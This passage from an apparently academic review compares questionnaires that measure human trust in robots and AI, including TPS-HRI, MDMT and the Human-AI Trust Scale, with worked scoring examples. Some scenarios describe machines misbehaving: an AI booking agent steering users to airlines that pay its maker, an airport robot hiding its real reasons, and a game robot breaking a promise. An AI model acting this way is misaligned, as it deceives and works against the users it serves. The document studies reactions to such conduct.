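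| Item | Answer (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Be dependable | 80 | 80 |
| Be reliable | 80 | 80 |
| Be unresponsive | 10 | 90 |
| Be predictable | 70 | 70 |
| Act consistently | 80 | 80 |
| Function successfully | 80 | 80 |
| Malfunction | 20 | 80 |
| Have errors | 30 | 70 |
| Provide feedback | 50 | 50 |
| Meet the needs of the task | 80 | 80 |
| Provide appropriate information | 60 | 60 |
| Communicate with people | 40 | 40 |
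| Perform exactly as instructed | 70 | 70 |
| Follow directions | 90 | 90 |

The scores add up to 1,020, and dividing by 14 gives 72.9. If the researcher forgot to reverse the scores for the three faults, the result would be 60, and more frequent malfunctions would raise the trust score.

The nurse gave the lowest scores to feedback and communication. These lower the total even though a supply robot may not need to talk to anyone. As a result, a robot that does its job perfectly but communicates little can score lower than one that communicates more but sometimes gets lost.

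None of the 14 items concerns honesty or good intentions. The 40-item form includes items on telling the truth and on being friendly and pleasant, but a few relational items have little effect on an average of 40. If the nurse changed her answer about telling the truth from 100 percent to 0, her overall score would fall by only 2.5 points.

### Why percentages follow performance

The question "What percentage of the time will this robot function successfully?" is about frequency, so people who have watched the robot work can answer it by counting. Two people who see it deliver seven parts out of ten may both answer 70, even if one would happily leave it alone with the stock and the other wants it removed from the building. They would probably differ on an agreement scale with the statement "I can trust the robot".

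Schaefer asks people to predict what the robot will do. Before they first meet the robot, they can answer only from expectation. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) uses an adapted version in the past tense, such as "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", which is close to asking how the robot has performed.

An experiment with a four-legged robot shows how closely some answers follow what the robot does. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with the robot on two jobs, fetching foam bricks and counting the bricks in a store. In each job the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants completed a 14-item TPS-HRI after each event. Their rating of how often the robot met the needs of the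 task fell from 86 to 41 after it failed to deliver bricks, and from 81 to 42 after it failed to count them. The robot had by then succeeded once and failed once in that job, so a rating based only on its success rate would have been 50.

In the brick-fetching job, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the robot failed and rose to 65.6 after it apologized, although it had done nothing in between to improve its record. Most of the recovery came from items about warmth and communication, while those about competence recovered only partly. Naderi and colleagues' item labels include being friendly and acting autonomously, which seem to come from Schaefer's longer form, so her 14-item version might have shown less recovery. Every participant received the apology, so without a comparison group that waited the same time and heard nothing, the experiment can't show how much of the recovery was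 due to the apology.

The percentage format has the advantage of using the same unit as a success rate. If the hospital robot completes 60 percent of its deliveries and the nurse expects it to function successfully 80 percent of the time, she overestimates it by 20 percentage points. This comparison works only for single items with a measurable counterpart. Her total of 72.9 also includes feedback and communication, so nobody could say what the correct total would be.

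Percentages also leave out how bad a failure is. A robot that drops a bandage once in a hundred trips has the same malfunction rate as one that runs into a patient just as often. Razin and Feigh describe work with air traffic control systems in which the type of failure mattered more than its frequency, and a single accident damaged trust more than frequent false alarms did. The TPS-HRI suits repeated measurement of performance-based trust when the failures are all about equally serious, but it needs to be used with another measure when one rare failure could hurt someone.

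### Unease beside a moving robot

Charalambous and colleagues made their scale of trust in industrial human-robot collaboration for people who work next to a robot arm. Its ten items, answered from 1 to 5, cover the robot's motion, whether it is safe to work with, and the reliability of the arm and its gripper. Items about discomfort need reverse scoring. A worker who knows that an arm has run for a year without a fault may still flinch when it swings past. This worker would give the arm a high percentage on the TPS-HRI but a low score for motion on this scale.

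This unease doesn't fit neatly into either performance-based or relation-based trust. A worker who fears being hit by the robot's arm feels vulnerable but doesn't suspect the robot of deceit, and some of the flinching may be a reflex that has little to do with what the worker believes about the robot.

In one study, Heron and Lau used 12 items adapted from the TPS-HRI and nine from the industrial scale, including "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Participants worked with a small talking robot to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. For some, it only answered questions and checked in after silences. For others, it also offered encouragement, responded to signs of frustration and suggested next steps. The researchers converted answers on the industrial scale to a range of 0 to 100. The averages below are for the 24 people whose robot could understand their speech well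 enough to hold a conversation.

| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS-HRI | 59 | 77 | .022 |
| Industrial scale, total | 39 | 67 | .004 |
| Industrial scale, reliability items | 40 | 65 | .012 |
| Industrial scale, affective items | 50 | 79 | .018 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 60% | 66% | .47 |

The industrial scale shows a larger difference, 28 points compared with 18. Scores on the two scales don't mean the same thing, even though the ranges look alike after the conversion. A 67 on the industrial scale is an average answer of about 3.7 out of 5, not 67 percent of the time. In standard deviations, the differences are closer, at about 1.3 and 1.0. With 24 people, that is no evidence that one scale is more sensitive than the other.

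The TPS-HRI score rose by 18 points although the puzzle results hardly changed. Percentages can still follow performance here, because the responsive robot performed better in conversation. The researchers coded its guidance as helpful in 84 percent of exchanges, compared with 68 percent for the neutral robot. Participants who judged the robot by what it said to them had good reason to give it a higher percentage.

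Heron and Lau also conclude that when communication breaks down, feelings of trust fall more than judgements of reliability. Adding the five people whose robot could barely understand them to the analysis cut the estimated benefit of responsiveness from 15.0 points to 7.2 on the industrial scale, and from 12.8 to 7.0 on the TPS-HRI. Both effects roughly halved, so the conclusion needs a larger study. For now, the best reason to use both scales is that their items cover different things.

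### Different names for the same thing

Results are hard to compare across these questionnaires because their makers use different names for similar subscales, and sometimes the same name for different ones. Razin and Feigh took the 25 multi-factor questionnaires with the best evidence, read their items and sorted the subscales into ten common factors.

| Common factor | Some of the names it goes by | Questionnaires (of 25) |
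|---|---|---|
| Capability-based trust | Reliability and competence (Körber), perceived reliability (HCT), performance-based functionality (TPS-HRI) | 19 |
| Affective trust | Intention of developers (Körber), purpose, helpfulness, benevolence | 15 |
| General trust | Trust in automation (Körber), faith (HCT) | 14 |
| Shared mental model | Understanding and predictability (Körber), perceived understandability (HCT), process | 12 |
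| Intention to use | Reliance, intention to adopt | 12 |
| Emotional response | Personal attachment (HCT), liking, warmth | 11 |
| Faith in technology | Propensity to trust (Körber), attitude | 10 |
| Structural trust | Integrity, fairness, honesty | 9 |
| Familiarity | Knowledge-based familiarity, social influence | 6 |
| Situation normality | Naturalness, social presence | 6 |

"Faith" has at least three meanings in these questionnaires, so a review that pooled every "faith" score would mix different things. For Muir it means confidence in how the machine will cope in future, and for Madsen and Gregor it means confidence without evidence. In other questionnaires it means a general attitude to technology that people bring with them.

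In this scheme, affective trust is the expectation that a machine will support the user's goals, and structural trust is the expectation that it will keep to norms, laws and agreements. Razin and Feigh place both under Law and Scheutz's relation-based trust, which would mean that questionnaires cover relation-based trust far better than behavioural measures do. But the count of 15 questionnaires with a factor for affective trust overstates the coverage, because subscales for helpfulness are included, and a program can be helpful without anyone thinking that it means well. Structural trust is closer to what Law and Scheutz meant by a sincere and ethical agent, and only nine of the 25 questionnaires measure it.

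Structural trust seems to matter, so it is a pity that questionnaires rarely measure it. Razin and Feigh pooled the results of studies that had measured several factors at once. General trust had a partial correlation of 0.47 with capability-based trust, 0.40 with structural trust and 0.37 with affective trust. The figure for structural trust comes from five studies that agreed closely, while results for the other two varied widely between studies. The intention to use a system was more closely related to capability-based trust (0.33) than to structural trust (0.12), but the figure for structural trust comes from a single study and could well be zero. People may consider whether a system keeps to the rules when they decide how much to trust it, but still use a system that breaks them if it works.

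These correlations are between answers on the same questionnaires, so they partly reflect how people tend to answer questions. Some of the evidence is also limited, since 15 of the 29 relationships that Razin and Feigh examined come from only one study each.

They see the ten factors as a sign that researchers are converging on one model of trust. Some of that agreement comes from how they did the sorting. Körber's items on developers' intentions appear under both affective trust and the shared mental model, and the HCT's technical competence is grouped with understandability instead of capability. Schaefer's factor for behaviour and communication is spread over three categories. Another pair of readers might have sorted them differently. A firmer test would be to give several of these questionnaires to the same people about the same machine and check whether scores on the supposedly matching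 subscales rise and fall together.

### The instruments side by side

The last column of the table below is based on the content of the items, regardless of what their developers call them. The table includes the TIAS and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) for comparison.

| Instrument | Items | Answers | Subscales | Kind of trust covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | 9 | Rating from low to high | None in practice | Performance-based |
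| HCT | 25 | Agreement | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | Performance-based, plus emotional attachment |
| Chancey | Taken from the HCT's 25 | Rating scale | Performance, process, purpose | Mostly performance-based |
| Körber | 19 | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, intention of developers, propensity to trust, trust in automation | Performance-based, plus trust in the developers |
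| Reliance Intention Scale | 10 | Agreement, 1 to 7 | None | Intention to rely, for either reason |
| TPS-HRI | 40 or 14 | 0 to 100% of the time | Four weak factors, usually one score | Performance-based, with a few relational items in the long form |
| Industrial collaboration scale | 10 | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Motion, safe co-operation, reliability | Performance-based, plus physical unease |
| TIAS | 12 | 1 to 7 | None, or trust and distrust | Both, mixed together |
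| MDMT | 20 (first version 16) | Rating scale up to 7 | Reliable, competent, ethical, transparent, benevolent | Both, scored separately |

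## The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust and whether moral questions fit machines

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, psychologists at Brown University, began work in 2017 on a questionnaire that would score trust in a machine's performance and trust in its morals separately. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain why the questionnaire asks about a robot's qualities. If a researcher knows what the robot has to do, the single question "Do you trust X to do Y?" may be enough. But a robot in a home or a hospital will do many things that nobody can list in advance. The researcher then has to ask people what qualities they see in the robot, and assume that their expectations of it follow from those qualities.

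Respondents to the MDMT rate single words, such as "skilled" and "sincere". In Mayer's terms, the scale measures perceived trustworthiness, which comes a step before the willingness to be vulnerable.

### From 62 words to 20 items

Ullman and Malle expected to find two dimensions of trust. They collected 62 words and phrases from the scientific literature and a thesaurus, and asked people online to place each one on a scale between capacity trust ("trusting that an agent is capable of completing a task") and personal trust ("trusting that an agent will not place you at risk"). They analyzed the responses using principal components analysis, a method related to factor analysis. The results suggested four groups of words instead, which they called capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

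In a second study, people sorted 32 trust words and five unrelated ones into five bins. Four bins stood for a reliable, a capable, a sincere and an ethical person, and the fifth was for everything else. For the words that best fitted each bin, 51 to 88 percent of people agreed on the placement. Korpan reports that Ullman and Malle kept the top three words for each dimension and added a fourth that seemed to fit, making 16 items.

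This sorting task was a weak test of whether there are four dimensions. People given four labelled bins will mostly use those bins, and any further kind of trustworthiness could only have gone under "other". There was no bin for benevolence, one of the three qualities in Mayer's model.

Ullman corrected this in his dissertation. He gave 92 people 41 terms, including new ones such as "kind" and "looks out for others", and let them sort the terms into two to six unlabelled groups. About three quarters made at least four groups. When they named their groups afterwards, the most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). An analysis of which terms people had put together also produced five groups.

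The free sorting is better evidence, though the result still depends on the words Ullman supplied. He had deliberately added several about kindness, so it isn't surprising that people grouped them. As in the work behind the Trust in Automation Scale, people were sorting words, not judging a robot.

The second version of the MDMT, from 2020, has 20 items in five subscales. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) lists them all.

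| First version (16 items) | Second version (20 items) |
|---|---|
| Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical: ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
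| Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent: transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| | Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The top two rows make up performance trust, which the first version called capacity trust, and the others make up moral trust. The revised version keeps 13 of the original 16 items. Respondents may misread one of the replacements, "transparent", which is meant as "candid", because engineers call a system transparent when users can see how it works. Someone who reads the word that way would give a machine a higher moral score for having a clear display.

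### Scoring one respondent

In *MDMT*, the instruction sheet for the first version, Ullman and Malle (2019) ask respondents to rate each word from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") or to choose "Does Not Fit". They recommend showing the words in blocks of four, one from each subscale, so that similar words don't appear side by side. A subscale's score is the average of its four ratings, and each broad score is the average of eight. "Does Not Fit" counts as a missing answer.

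Suppose Nina has used an AI agent to book her flights for a year. It has never made a booking mistake, but she has discovered that it favours airlines that pay its maker.

| Subscale | Nina's ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 6, 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 |
| Capable | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.75 |
| Ethical | 2, does not fit, does not fit, 1 | 1.5 |
| Sincere | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 |

Nina's eight performance ratings add up to 47, so her capacity trust is 5.88. Her six moral ratings add up to 15, and dividing by six gives a moral trust of 2.5. If the researcher divided by eight, the two words she skipped would count as zeros, as though she had called the agent completely unprincipled on them, and the score would fall to 1.88.

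The average of all 14 of her ratings is 4.43, which looks like mild approval. This average also gives more weight to performance, because both words she skipped were moral ones.

Missing answers can cause problems even when the scale is scored correctly. Nina's ethical score depends on only two words. Someone who skipped all eight moral words would have no moral score, so a group's average moral trust describes only the people who were willing to judge the machine's morals.

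*Measurement of Trust in Automation* counts the skipping rule as a strength because it makes the questionnaire usable with a wider range of machines. Researchers can also leave out whole subscales. For studies that track trust over time, Malle and Ullman report that a ten-item form with two words per subscale works well and keeps people from mindlessly rating the same 20 words.

### What happens when a robot changes

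In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tested whether the four subscales of the first version respond to different qualities of a robot. They recruited 798 people online and analysed answers from 759. Each person read about a robot in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane and rated it on all 16 words. They then read that the robot's behaviour had changed and rated it again. The change improved or worsened one of four qualities, which made 32 conditions (4 robots × 4 qualities × 2 directions) with about 25 people in each. The airport robot, which picked out suspicious travellers for body searches, changed as follows.

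| Quality | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 10 times out of 10, up from 7 | Completes it 4 times out of 10, down from 7 |
| Capable | Works by itself | Works only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Follows all of the airport's procedures, where it had followed most | Disregards the procedures |
| Sincere | Gives its reason for choosing a traveller | Doesn't give the real reason |

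Every subscale rose after good news and fell after bad news. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for 43 percent of the variation in changes to reliable scores, 39 percent for capable, and 17 percent each for ethical and sincere. Reliable and capable scores moved together, as did ethical and sincere scores, rather than each subscale responding mainly to news about its own quality. A principal components analysis of the changes found two components, one with all eight performance words and the other with all eight moral words.

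The pattern best supports two kinds of trust, but the experiment couldn't fairly test for four. The changes in capability and sincerity accounted for at most 3 percent of the variation in ratings. This is unsurprising, because a robot that waits for a supervisor may be just as skilled as before, and travellers may not expect an airport robot to tell them why it picked them.

The two kinds of trust were also only partly separate. News about ethics accounted for 13 to 23 percent of the variation, depending on the subscale, so it also affected judgements of performance. This makes sense, because a security robot that ignores procedures is both less ethical and less dependable. A cleaner test would keep the robot's work identical and change only its conduct, for example by having it gossip about the travellers afterwards.

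The second version did better in the last study of Ullman's *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), where all five subscales responded differently to different news. According to Malle and Ullman, the benevolent score changed more than the other scores when people learned that an agent was kind or unkind, and it changed more after this news than after any other. The evidence is encouraging, but people who read about a robot's kindness and then rate it on the word "kind" may be showing little more than that they understood the text.

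In practice, the subscales often correlate at more than 0.5, and analyses typically find only two factors. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may distinguish more kinds of trust in general than they do when judging a particular robot. They also point out that principal components analysis tends to group correlated items, so it may not be the best way to decide whether separate subscales are useful. They would rather test what each subscale predicts. Until someone has done that, the two broad scores are safer to use, unless researchers have predicted in advance which subscale will change.

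The moral items seem to measure something other than emotional attachment. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) analysed them together with scales of cognitive and affective trust. Most of the ethical and sincere items formed a third factor, though "sincere" overlapped with the other factors. This fits the example of an auditor whom people trust but don't like.

### Moral trust in use

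Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, used the MDMT with a real robot, a small humanoid that an experimenter secretly controlled. Participants teamed up with it to play a game in which the robot mimed or described a word and the person had to guess it. They could win a chocolate and lose it again by guessing wrongly. In the first three parts, the robot displayed its skill, then referred to things in the room, and then admitted its limitations. In the fourth, it insulted its partner or played against them. In the fifth, it apologised and behaved well. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each part.

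Moral trust was significantly lower after the robot turned nasty than after the first part (*p* = .003), while performance trust had not changed significantly (*p* = .07). These results come from only 14 of the 24 participants, because technical problems with the robot forced the researchers to discard the data from the other ten. With so few people, a *p* of .07 is not evidence that performance trust stayed the same. Jelínek and Fischer also don't report a direct comparison of the two declines, which they would need to show that the betrayal affected mainly moral trust. Everyone went through the five parts in the same order, so boredom could have lowered the later ratings, although it wouldn't explain why overall trust recovered after the apology.

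Larger studies have found that the two scores move together in some cases where one might expect them to separate. In *A Touching Connection*, Law, Malle and Scheutz showed people videos of about 20 seconds in which a robot helped someone with a computer problem. In half of the videos, the robot also touched the person's shoulder. In the first experiment, with 538 people in the analysis, the touch raised moral trust from 3.96 to 4.40. Its effect on performance trust was smaller and not significant (*p* = .075), so a relational gesture appears to have produced relational trust.

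In a later experiment with 335 people, the same touch had no effect on either score when participants knew nothing about the robot's purpose. The touch lowered both scores among participants who read that its designers had made the robot to please customers or to work efficiently, and who had not first seen it shake the person's hand. Moral trust was lower by 0.86 points and performance trust by 1.04 points, even though the robot solved the computer problem equally well with or without the touch.

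*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports a similar result from a study in which a robot or a human advised someone either to act or not to act. Advisers who recommended action got higher moral scores than those who recommended inaction (4.41 compared with 3.80). The robot's capacity score differed even more, at 5.15 for recommending action and 3.86 for recommending inaction. People may reasonably think that giving good moral advice takes skill. They may also just rate an adviser higher on everything when they like its recommendation, so a fall in the performance score doesn't prove that people have noticed a fault in the machine's work.

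### Gaps in the published validation

*Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, the George Mason University entry in the HRI Scale Database, lists the first version of the scale as meeting 8 of 13 criteria, or 62 percent, compared with 46 percent for the Trust in Automation Scale. The reviewers found a definition of trust, a test of the factor structure and reliability figures. They did not find the full list of 62 words, the item loadings, an explanation of why Ullman and Malle removed particular words, or any validity test.

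The HRI Scale Database gives the second version only 23 percent, or 3 of 13. That score is for a short workshop paper, and the reviewers note that much of the missing information is in Ullman's dissertation. The score is also slightly harsh, because it gives no credit for reliability although Malle and Ullman report alphas from the .70s to the .90s for the two versions. Still, the paper doesn't list the 20 items, and a researcher who wants to know how the newer and supposedly better version was developed has to find the dissertation.

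Korpan also warns that the scale might work less well after a real interaction, because participants in the validation studies read sentences about a robot. Korpan's other concern is that the participants did not represent the population of the United States or the world. They came from an online marketplace for small jobs, and in one study 76.5 percent described themselves as non-Hispanic white.

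Malle and Ullman accept that the scale needs more testing and have asked its users to contribute data to a joint validation. They see a deeper problem in the lack of an agreed standard to test it against. Researchers can check a new thermometer in boiling water, but they have no robot whose level of sincerity is already known. They will have to develop the test cases and the questionnaire together.

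### When people decline to answer

Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, asked whether moral words make sense to the people who have to rate robots on them. In their first study, 78 people read about the guide robot that went into the wrong room and later tried to lead people out of a smoky building. Each person then completed the Reliance Intention Scale, the 14-item TPS-HRI, or one of the two ten-word halves of an early version of the MDMT. Besides the usual seven levels of agreement, they could answer "Non-applicable to robots in general" or "Non-applicable to this robot", and had to explain every answer.

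In the second study, 126 people answered all four sets in random order, without explaining their answers. Some read the evacuation story, and the others read about the humanoid robot that promised not to freeze their spaceship in a game and then froze it. About half could choose the two non-applicable options, and the rest had to rate every item. The table shows the average share of items that people marked as non-applicable to any robot.

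| Items | Study 1, evacuation | Study 2, evacuation | Study 2, game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Intention Scale | 0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| TPS-HRI | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| MDMT, capable and reliable | 6.7% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| MDMT, sincere and ethical | 34.3% | 19.4% | 4.0% |

The figure of 34.3 percent comes from only 21 people, whose answers varied a great deal. Nearly half said that "principled" couldn't apply to any robot, more than for any other word, and nine said the same about "truthful" and "benevolent". The current MDMT still includes "principled" and "benevolent" but not "truthful" or "scrupulous", so its refusal rate could be higher or lower.

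Performance items had a different problem, which was that some didn't fit the particular robot being rated. In the first study, people marked 14.7 percent of the TPS-HRI items as non-applicable to it. More than a third did so for "provide appropriate information" and almost a third for "communicate with people". They did so because this robot didn't talk, not because they objected to a talking robot.

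Both studies used the same evacuation story, but people ruled out 34.3 percent of moral items for any robot in one study and 19.4 percent in the other. The difference could be due to chance, since the groups were small. Having to justify each answer may also have made people think harder about whether a robot can be principled.

The drop from 19.4 to 4.0 percent within the second study is more important, because what applies to robots in general shouldn't depend on which robot someone has just read about. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's ideas about robots are fragile, and that people readily start thinking of a robot in human terms when the situation seems social. The share of moral items marked "Non-applicable to this robot" also fell, from 12.5 to 1.7 percent, so even if some participants didn't distinguish carefully between the two non-applicable answers, that doesn't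 explain the result.

The study can't show what made the difference. The game robot had a humanlike body, spoke, made a promise, broke it and apologised, while the guide robot had no humanlike body and did none of these things. The promise may matter most, since reading about a broken promise gives people an obvious reason to consider whether the robot is honest. A further study could test this by giving the guide robot a voice and a promise without changing its body.

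### The middle of the scale

If a fifth or a third of moral ratings come from people who think the question makes no sense, forcing them to answer could distort the results. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found no sign of this in the average scores. In the evacuation story, the robot scored 4.03 out of 7 on the sincere and ethical words whether or not people could decline to answer. In the game story, it scored 3.20 when they could decline and 3.43 when they couldn't, a difference that was not significant. But with only about 30 people in each group, the study could not rule out that forcing answers raised the game story score by as much as 0.8 points.

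The averages may also have stayed the same because of middle answers, which would make their stability less reassuring. People were more likely to choose "Neither disagree nor agree" for items that others had marked as non-applicable. For the moral words, the researchers estimated that the odds of a middle answer were about three times as high for an item that 30 percent of people had marked this way as for one that nobody had marked. The middle answer counts as 4, and the guide robot's average was already 4.03, so any number of middle answers would have barely changed it.

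Middle answers to items that don't apply would lower the score of a robot that people admired. If its applicable items average 6 and people give the middle answer, 4, to the remaining third, its score falls to 5.33, although nobody thinks less of it. The same answers would raise the score of a robot that people despised, so two very different robots would look more alike than they are.

The meaning of a middle answer is less clear. If people chose it only because they could not decline to answer, they should have chosen it less often when they could decline, but the researchers found no significant difference. Some participants in the first study had chosen it because the story included too little information about the robot. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues therefore suggest adding a third option, "Not enough information".

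Part of the problem comes from their answer format, which had seven levels of agreement. The MDMT's own scale runs from 0 to 7, so it has eight points and no midpoint. An undecided person has to choose between 3 and 4 or select "Does Not Fit". Researchers who put the words on a seven-point scale and leave out "Does Not Fit" give respondents a neutral midpoint and no way to indicate that a word doesn't apply.

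The problem is worse with the TPS-HRI because people tended to answer 0 percent when an item didn't seem to apply, which pulls the robot's score towards the bottom of the scale instead of the middle.

### Honest because it cannot lie

People's explanations in the first study show how they were able to rate a robot's character. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues grouped the explanations for words about sincerity and ethics and noted which ratings usually went with each group.

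| Reason | Example | Usual rating |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't be the opposite | "I don't see how the robot can be disingenuous." | Often strong agreement |
| Robots can't lie or mean harm | A robot is honest because it is unable to deceive | High |
| The word means something else for robots | "Even if they say something that is dishonest, it is honest to them." | Moderately high |
| The programmer decides | "Robots are only as good as their creator." | Varied |
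| Robots have no feelings | A robot can't be kind without emotions | Low |
| Only humans have this quality | Being principled is a human trait | Neutral or low |
| The robot did its job badly | It went to the wrong room first | Low |
| The story says too little | Nobody could tell from this description | Neutral |

Two people who agree that a robot has no inner life can still give it opposite moral scores. One may call it honest because it can't lie, while the other calls it unkind because it can't care. The average of their answers is a middling score that describes neither view. If a design change made more people think about the robot's lack of feelings, its moral score would fall even if it behaved the same way.

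A high score given for the first two reasons isn't what most people mean by trust in someone's honesty. Respondents who reason this way are describing a limit on what the machine can do, as they would be if they said that a calculator can't lie. Philosophers who think that people can rely on machines but not trust them would probably agree with these respondents. Such a score is also a poor guide to the future, since somebody who believes that robots can't lie has no reason to watch for lies.

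People who gave the robot a lower rating on a moral item because it went to the wrong room were judging its performance. If many respondents do this, it would help explain why the two halves of the MDMT correlate so strongly.

### Dropping the moral items or keeping them

These results give researchers several reasons to leave moral words out of studies of simple machines. Many respondents consider the words a category mistake, and those who do answer use them in incompatible ways. Asking whether a vacuum cleaner is sincere may also lead respondents to think that it could be. A questionnaire that applied equally well to every robot would make studies easier to compare. Malle and Ullman accept part of this argument when they suggest that the performance subscales may be enough for machines such as self-driving cars. That example is not very convincing, though, because McGrath and colleagues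 found that participants trusted even a self-driving car less when it had behaved without integrity.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues want to keep the moral items. An item that seems absurd in one situation may make sense in another, as with the game robot, so nobody can draw up a permanent list of words that don't apply to robots. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can prompt social reactions from its owners. Some people think of machines in social terms much more readily than others, and this may affect whether they trust a machine too much. Researchers would miss these differences if they removed the moral items.

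Their solution is to let people decline to answer and to report how often people do so. They recommend a scale from "dishonest" to "honest", with separate boxes for "n/a to this robot", "n/a to robots in general" and "not enough information". The boxes are a clear improvement. The scale is more doubtful because it places honesty and dishonesty at two ends of one dimension, an assumption that research on the Trust in Automation Scale has called into question.

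Their case for keeping the items is stronger, provided that researchers treat a refusal to answer as a result and not just as missing data. Suppose 95 percent of people rate a humanoid robot's sincerity but only 60 percent rate a plain box's. The box's average comes from the people most inclined to see character in machines, so it could be as high as the humanoid's even if most people regard the two differently. Reporting the percentages next to the averages would reveal the difference. Researchers could also test whether the moral items give people ideas about the robot that they didn't already have. They could give the items to only half of the participants before an unrelated task with the robot, then compare how much the two groups confide in it.

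In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle says that about 20 percent of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that they decline more often for simpler robots. He thinks the critical point for language models is whether people in fact treat them as agents that have trustworthiness. He proposes studying the conditions under which people do, such as how a model communicates, who owns it and what it is for.

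## Questionnaires for chatbots and generative AI

People have more reason to question the sincerity of a chatbot than that of most robots. A chatbot can thank its user, apologise and sympathise, and it writes fluently even when what it writes is false. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that in each exchange users judge both whether the answer is accurate and useful and whether the system seems attentive and trustworthy as a partner.

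Chatbots also make the older items about performance harder to answer. A user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to find scientific papers can't give a single answer to "The system is reliable". Users often can't check the output. Someone who asks for a summary because they have no time to read the report can't tell whether the summary is right, and may judge it by how confident it sounds.

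The newer scales add items about friendship, care and emotional support, mainly because chatbots talk with their users. Several still refer to "AI" or "LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) without specifying a task.

### From 72 items to 22

Sun and colleagues designed the Human-AI Trust Scale to cover both judgements in one questionnaire. They took 63 items from earlier questionnaires, including the Trust in Automation Scale and measures of trust between people. They also interviewed 12 people about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and held two focus groups of four. Most of what people said fitted an existing item, but the researchers added nine new items, bringing the pool to 72. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, so the new items may miss older users' concerns.

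The first sample of 1,546 people, about half in China and half in the United States, answered the full pool of items. The researchers dropped items that loaded weakly or on several factors, then removed near-duplicates until 22 were left. A second sample of 1,426 people from the two countries answered the short version. A four-factor model fitted their answers well, with a comparative fit index of 0.956 and a root mean square error of approximation of 0.055.

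| Factor | Items | Example | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" | 0.94 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "I think that AI performs its role very well" | 0.86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | The AI would not think the user's worries were silly | 0.81 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" | 0.89 |

Four of the five risk items are distrust items from the Trust in Automation Scale. Sun and colleagues take the risk factor as evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. But these five items are the only ones in which agreeing means rating the AI negatively, so the factor may again result from the wording.

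Several of the benevolence and integrity items fit a chatbot awkwardly because they come from a 1982 questionnaire about trust in a particular person. One item is that the AI would not criticise the user in front of other people. A chatbot in a private window has no audience, so a user may agree because the chatbot can't do otherwise, which is also why some of Chita-Tegmark's participants called a robot honest. Another item is that the AI would not discuss the user's concerns with others, which depends at least as much on how the company handles its data as on the AI itself. Sun and colleagues interpret the whole factor as trust in institutions, yet none of its items mentions the AI's maker, a regulator or a law.

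The items were about as strongly related to their factors in China as in the United States. But Chinese and American respondents with the same level of trust tended to answer some items differently, so a difference between the countries' raw averages may not reflect a difference in trust.

### Six kinds of user

Sun and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of scores, and settled on six profiles in the second sample.

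| Profile | Share | Affective trust | Competence trust | Benevolence and integrity | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High | High | High | Low |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | Low | High | High | Low |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low | Low | Low | High |
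| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High | High | High | High |

The profiles show that a person's levels of different kinds of trust usually match but can differ. About 83 percent of people were consistently favourable, middling or unfavourable. The rational trusters, the uncertain distrusters and the high-risk trusters, who made up the other 17 percent or so, had more mixed views. The rational trusters are the clearest case of performance-based trust without attachment.

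The high-risk trusters, about 53 people, are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that someone may value a chatbot's emotional support while suspecting its commercial motives. But people who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on both trust and risk. Higher AI literacy predicted membership of this group, but participants rated their own literacy, and a tendency to agree would raise those ratings too.

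The number of profiles is also partly a matter of judgement. A standard index that balances fit against complexity kept improving with seven and eight profiles, but another test did not support adding a seventh (*p* = .057).

### When benevolence and integrity merge

In 2023, Choung, David and Ross published an 11-item scale of trust in AI based on Mayer's model of trust at work. They drew the items from three dimensions: benevolence or helpfulness, integrity or reliability, and competence or functionality. In exploratory factor analysis, the first two formed a single factor, which they called human-like trust. They called the other factor functionality trust. Human-like trust is not purely relation-based, because the integrity dimension includes reliability.

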